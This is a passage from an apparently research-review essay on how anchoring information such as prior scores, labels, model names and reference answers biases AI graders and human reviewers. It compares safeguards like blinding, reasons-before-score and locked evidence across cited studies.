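| Supply background knowledge, but not the answer | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Give the model another turn to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Train the model on its own unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Have the model set a standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The differences of two or three points are only a few questions, so they could easily be chance. Giving Llama background knowledge made it considerably worse, perhaps because the extra text also contained numbers. Huang and colleagues also tried having the models choose each word by contrasting an earlier layer's predictions with the final layer's, but this made little difference.

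Setting a standard first worked best for Llama, and it looks more promising for grading than Qwen's total suggests. On questions that asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, the share of anchored answers fell from 38.3 to 19.0 percent for Llama and from 43.3 to 34.5 percent for Qwen. On questions that followed an irrelevant number, that share rose for both models, but the researchers counted any large change there as anchoring, and a longer process may simply make answers vary more. A prior score is more like the first kind of anchor because it could be the answer.

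The equivalent for a grader would be to decide what a 3 or a 4 requires before reading the prior score. Results on trivia questions don't show how well this would work, particularly since the models least anchored on trivia weren't the ones least affected by prior scores.

### Reasons before the score

A language model writes its output in order, so its reasons can influence the score only if they come first. Reasons written after the score may merely justify it.

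Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tested the order of reasons and score on a grader that rated the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Four rounds of changes to the instructions, including stricter definitions and a request for step-by-step checks, did not increase how often the grader matched the reference scores exactly. Wahi then moved the reasons ahead of the score without changing the rubric's wording. Exact matches rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

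The rise looks smaller as a count, since the grader matched the reference score exactly on 28 repositories, compared with 23 in the previous round and 25 with the original prompt. Each figure comes from a single run, although rerunning an unchanged test usually moved Wahi's results by no more than one case. Senior engineers produced only 15 of the reference scores. A model tuned to agree with them produced the other 39, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that model.

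Some developers have the grader give its score before its rationale. The grader in *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which tests models on the security of mobile networks, gives four scores and then a short rationale, so that the rationale won't influence the scores. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, describes four grading prompts that vary whether the grader sees a reference answer and whether it writes out its reasoning. The benchmark's results come from the prompt that includes the reference and asks for a verdict without reasoning. This saves output tokens but leaves an auditor with no reasoning to check.

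Wahi's result and the GPT-4.1 result are compatible. The code grader had no outside anchor, so the main risk was its own hasty score. GPT-4.1 had seen a failing score before it began its analysis, and that score could influence both its reasons and its grade. Having a grader give its reasons before its score is therefore sensible once the developer has removed the anchor, but it is a poor substitute for removing it.

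### What a developer can safely remove

The best evidence that removing anchoring information works comes from people. Clinical assessors who know which patients received a new treatment tend to exaggerate its benefit, and appraisers who know the contract price value homes higher. For AI graders, Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant metadata but didn't test this separately. A test was hardly necessary, because the prompt without the metadata is their comparison condition, so the shift is zero by definition. It remains uncertain how much useful information is lost along with the metadata.

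Developers can remove attempt numbers, old scores and model names from the prompt or a human reviewer's packet without weakening the new grade as an independent check. An attempt number doesn't indicate how good the current draft is. An old score may be informative, but the developer can combine it with the new one later. A model's name might help predict the quality of its answer, but in a comparison of models the developer wants to test that prediction.

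A grader might still identify the author after the name is removed. Chae and colleagues used prewritten sentences, which ruled this out, but in ordinary grading a model may favor its own writing even without seeing a name.

Blind graders can still often tell better work from worse. *ProofJudge* (2026) tested blind grading on 218 pairs of proofs from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the proof-checking language Lean. Human reviewers had sent back the earlier version in each pair and accepted the later one. AI graders scored each version separately, without knowing that another existed, and gave the accepted version the higher score in 63.5 to 80.8 percent of pairs, depending on the model. The best grader, Claude Sonnet 5, had also helped select pairs with significant differences, which may have made its task easier. The experiment didn't include graders who knew the history, so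 it doesn't measure whether blinding made the grades less accurate.

Reviewers in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) were partially blinded when they judged how faithfully Lean proofs followed the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*. They saw Euclid's proof, which they needed for the comparison, but not which method had produced the Lean proof.

### What the grader still needs

Grading independently doesn't make up for lacking the relevant facts. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, but answered that the passages didn't settle the question. An AI grader given only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. It identified the mistake when it was also given the passages.

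The researchers measured the same problem on a larger set of claims. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed items a grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the worst grader with the source scored far higher than the best one without it.

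Hiding too much from a grader can make its feedback worse than none. In one test, a system revised its answers using a grader's feedback, and a program checked how many of the user's constraints each answer met. When the grader couldn't see the task, the share of constraints met fell from 84 to 70 percent. When the system revised without feedback, the share reached 87 percent. A grader that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much as one that saw neither. This is a realistic risk because developers often put their rules in a system prompt that the grader never receives.

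Graders who saw only the most relevant 11 percent of a source still found 98 percent of the errors that graders found with the whole source. But whoever chooses that 11 percent can steer the grader, and this is a particular concern when a developer selects the evidence for an outside reviewer. Including too much is usually safer. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

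Kumar and colleagues also found two ways to reduce false complaints without hiding anything from the grader. Telling the grader which requirements the answer had to meet cut false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, the largest reduction among the four kinds of input they compared. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88.

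The effect of stated requirements suggests that a pipeline could turn an earlier reviewer's criticism into a requirement instead of passing on the score. If a reviewer gave a draft a 2 because it lacked a calculation, the software could leave out the 2 and add "the answer must include the calculation" to the requirements for the next draft. The grader would then know what to check but not how harshly the reviewer had judged the old draft. Someone would have to confirm that the requirement was fair, because a mistaken one could lower the new grade just as an old score could.

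Building each grading prompt from a list of permitted fields is safer than deleting forbidden ones from a long conversation. Every grade then needs a fresh call. This costs little when the source is short, but the developer has to pay for a long source again with every draft.

### Graders that answer the question first

Staged disclosure still gives the grader useful information, but later. In one version, the grader answers the question before seeing anyone else's answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with eleven models in *Do Before You Judge*. Each model answered a question in one call, then judged a weaker model's response to the same question in another, with its own answer supplied as the reference.

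The response being graded can also sway a grader. When the eleven graders reasoned step by step without a reference, the share of responses they called correct was on average 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share. Whether a grader could answer a question was also only weakly related to whether it judged the response correctly. Lin and colleagues calculated 33 correlations between the two, adjusted for whether the response was right, and 25 were below 0.3. When the graders used references they had written themselves, 22 of the 33 were above 0.5.

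The stronger link helps only if the grader's own answers are good. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, grading with self-written references beat ordinary step-by-step grading for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ between datasets.

A grader that accepts only responses matching its own answer will reject correct responses whenever its own answer is wrong. If it answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and the response's correctness doesn't depend on the grader's, it will reject 20 percent of correct responses. If it answers 40 percent correctly, it will reject 60 percent of them. It will accept a wrong response only when it has reached the same wrong answer, which sometimes happens because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

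This method requires the grader to write one extra answer per question, which it can reuse for every response to that question. It may suit tasks with many good answers less well, because the grader's own essay or story is only one more example to compare against. Lin and colleagues included creative writing, and self-written references strengthened the link between answering and judging there too, for all eleven graders. But a stronger link doesn't by itself make the grades more accurate. The tests included no prior scores, so they don't show whether such scores would influence a grader less if it had its own answer.

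### Locking the evidence before scoring

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The grader compares two summaries in three steps:

1. It writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the text that supports each note. It doesn't give a verdict.
2. The software locks the notes, and the grader scores each summary using only them.
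3. The grader combines the scores into a verdict and justifies it from the locked notes.

Five small open-weight models graded pairs of summaries. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so the right verdict was usually a tie. The researchers labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older summarization method. After the grader gave a verdict, they swapped the labels and let it judge again. In separate tests, they padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone.

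The table compares the procedure with two alternatives, asking for a verdict straight away and asking the grader to consider the four criteria. Each range covers the five models.

| Measure | Immediate verdict | Four criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent summaries called a tie, labels hidden | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were swapped | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
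| Verdicts moved towards a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts moved towards a more confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria seems to have made graders more vulnerable to padding and confident language. That fits GPT-4.1's larger shift when it reasoned step by step. But the printed prompt for the four-criteria version puts the verdict before the explanation, so those graders may have done little reasoning before deciding.

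Proof-Before-Preference looks much better, but the labels appear in its prompt from the first step. The test can therefore show only that quoting evidence first reduced the labels' influence on graders, not whether hiding the labels would help.

The large fall in changed verdicts also needs a control. Models sometimes change an answer when asked again, possibly because the repeated question implies that the first answer was wrong. Tapwal and colleagues didn't ask for a second verdict with the same labels, so it's unclear how many changes the new labels caused. The 76 to 85 percent rate of change is still higher than random choices between two summaries would produce, which is about half.

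Some of the stability may come from giving more ties. A grader that calls every pair a tie never changes its verdict and is right about identical summaries, but it misses cases where one summary is slightly better. The labels also contained no evidence about quality, so keeping the original verdict was always correct. But a developer who plans to reveal a reference answer needs a grader that changes its verdict when the reference exposes a mistake. A follow-up test could show the grader a useful correction for some pairs and a useless label for others, then count how often it changes its verdict in each case.

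The procedure's prompts must run one after another, which slows grading. Tapwal and colleagues call the overhead modest but didn't measure it, and they report no confidence intervals. Larger models might follow the locked notes more reliably, or might need them less.

### Delaying information for people

Gao and colleagues had Duolingo's annotators label sentences before seeing any model's labels, partly because of an experiment in which people accepted most of the themes GPT-4 suggested. The project had no comparison group that saw the model's labels first, so its results can't show how much anchoring this order prevented.

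Comparing the old and new labels doesn't fill that gap, because the guidelines also changed. For a speaker's gender, agreement between the two sets of labels, measured by kappa, was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. This difference probably reflects different conventions for inferring gender rather than different amounts of anchoring.

The model also influenced the project in ways that the delay couldn't prevent. GPT-4o helped experts draft the guidelines, and its disagreements with the old labels helped determine which sentences the annotators saw. Later, a senior expert audited some labels at random and also reviewed disagreements between annotators and a model. Reviewing disagreements can correct an annotator's mistake, but it can't find a mistake that the annotator and the model share. When labels are binary, every label changed in such a review also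 changes to the model's label. Auditing as many agreements as disagreements would show whether this matters, though it would take more of the expert's time.

Controlled experiments with people have found little evidence that delaying a suggestion improves final answers. The clinicians studied by Everett and colleagues did about equally well whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's opinion. The delay did preserve an unaided answer, which helps a developer measure the AI's influence. But the AI was usually right, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether delay protects against a bad suggestion.

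Forensic science has the most carefully designed procedures, but the experiments test only parts of them. Oberlader and Verschuere's negative result is evidence against delaying irrelevant details that a grader never needs. It doesn't test the DNA procedure, which delays information the analyst does need, the suspect's profile. The older experiment with 12 document examiners supports removing biasing information more than delaying it, because half of the examiners never received it.

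A developer could test staged disclosure more directly with AI graders than forensic scientists can with people. The developer would randomly assign each answer to one of four procedures: no reference, a reference from the start, a reference after the grader has recorded evidence, or a reference after it has recorded a score. Some references would be wrong, so comparing the final grades with trusted grades would show whether delaying the reference preserves the benefit of good references while reducing the harm from bad ones.

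### The safeguards compared

| Anchor | Safeguard | Best evidence | Cost | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior score or attempt number | Remove it and use a fresh call | Seven of eight graders gave lower scores when Kapetanovic and colleagues included this metadata | Losing a useful second opinion, unless the developer combines the scores later | How much accuracy graders lose when prior scores are informative |
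| Earlier label | Warn the grader to ignore it | Accuracy loss fell from 7.76 points to zero on one set of messages | About 6% more tokens in the scoring test | Mixtures of right and wrong labels; newer models |
| The grader's own first score | Put reasons before the score | Wahi found exact agreement rising from 42.6% to 51.9% | Longer output if the grader didn't already give reasons | Prompts that also contain an outside anchor |
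| Model name | Remove it | Chae and colleagues found higher scores for work labeled as the grader's own | Almost none | How often graders recognize the author's style anyway |
| Statement of expectations or stakes | Remove it | Gupta and colleagues found small, uneven shifts in verdicts | Almost none | Whether neutral text of the same length has the same effect |
| The response being graded | Have the grader answer the question first | Lin and colleagues found a benefit for graders above about 50% accuracy on MMLU Pro | One extra answer per question; good responses rejected when that answer is wrong | Resistance to prior scores; choosing between two responses |
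| Labels, padding and confident tone | Lock quoted evidence before scoring | Tapwal and colleagues found that 5–22% of verdicts changed, compared with 76–85% | Several prompts in sequence; more ties | Large models; whether graders still accept useful corrections |
| Reference answer | Reveal it after a first judgment | Forensic practice, without a direct test on AI graders | At least one extra judgment per answer | Final accuracy compared with showing the reference from the start |
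| AI label shown to a person | Reveal it after the person's own label | Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in clinicians' scores | The time to label everything unaided | Protection against wrong suggestions |
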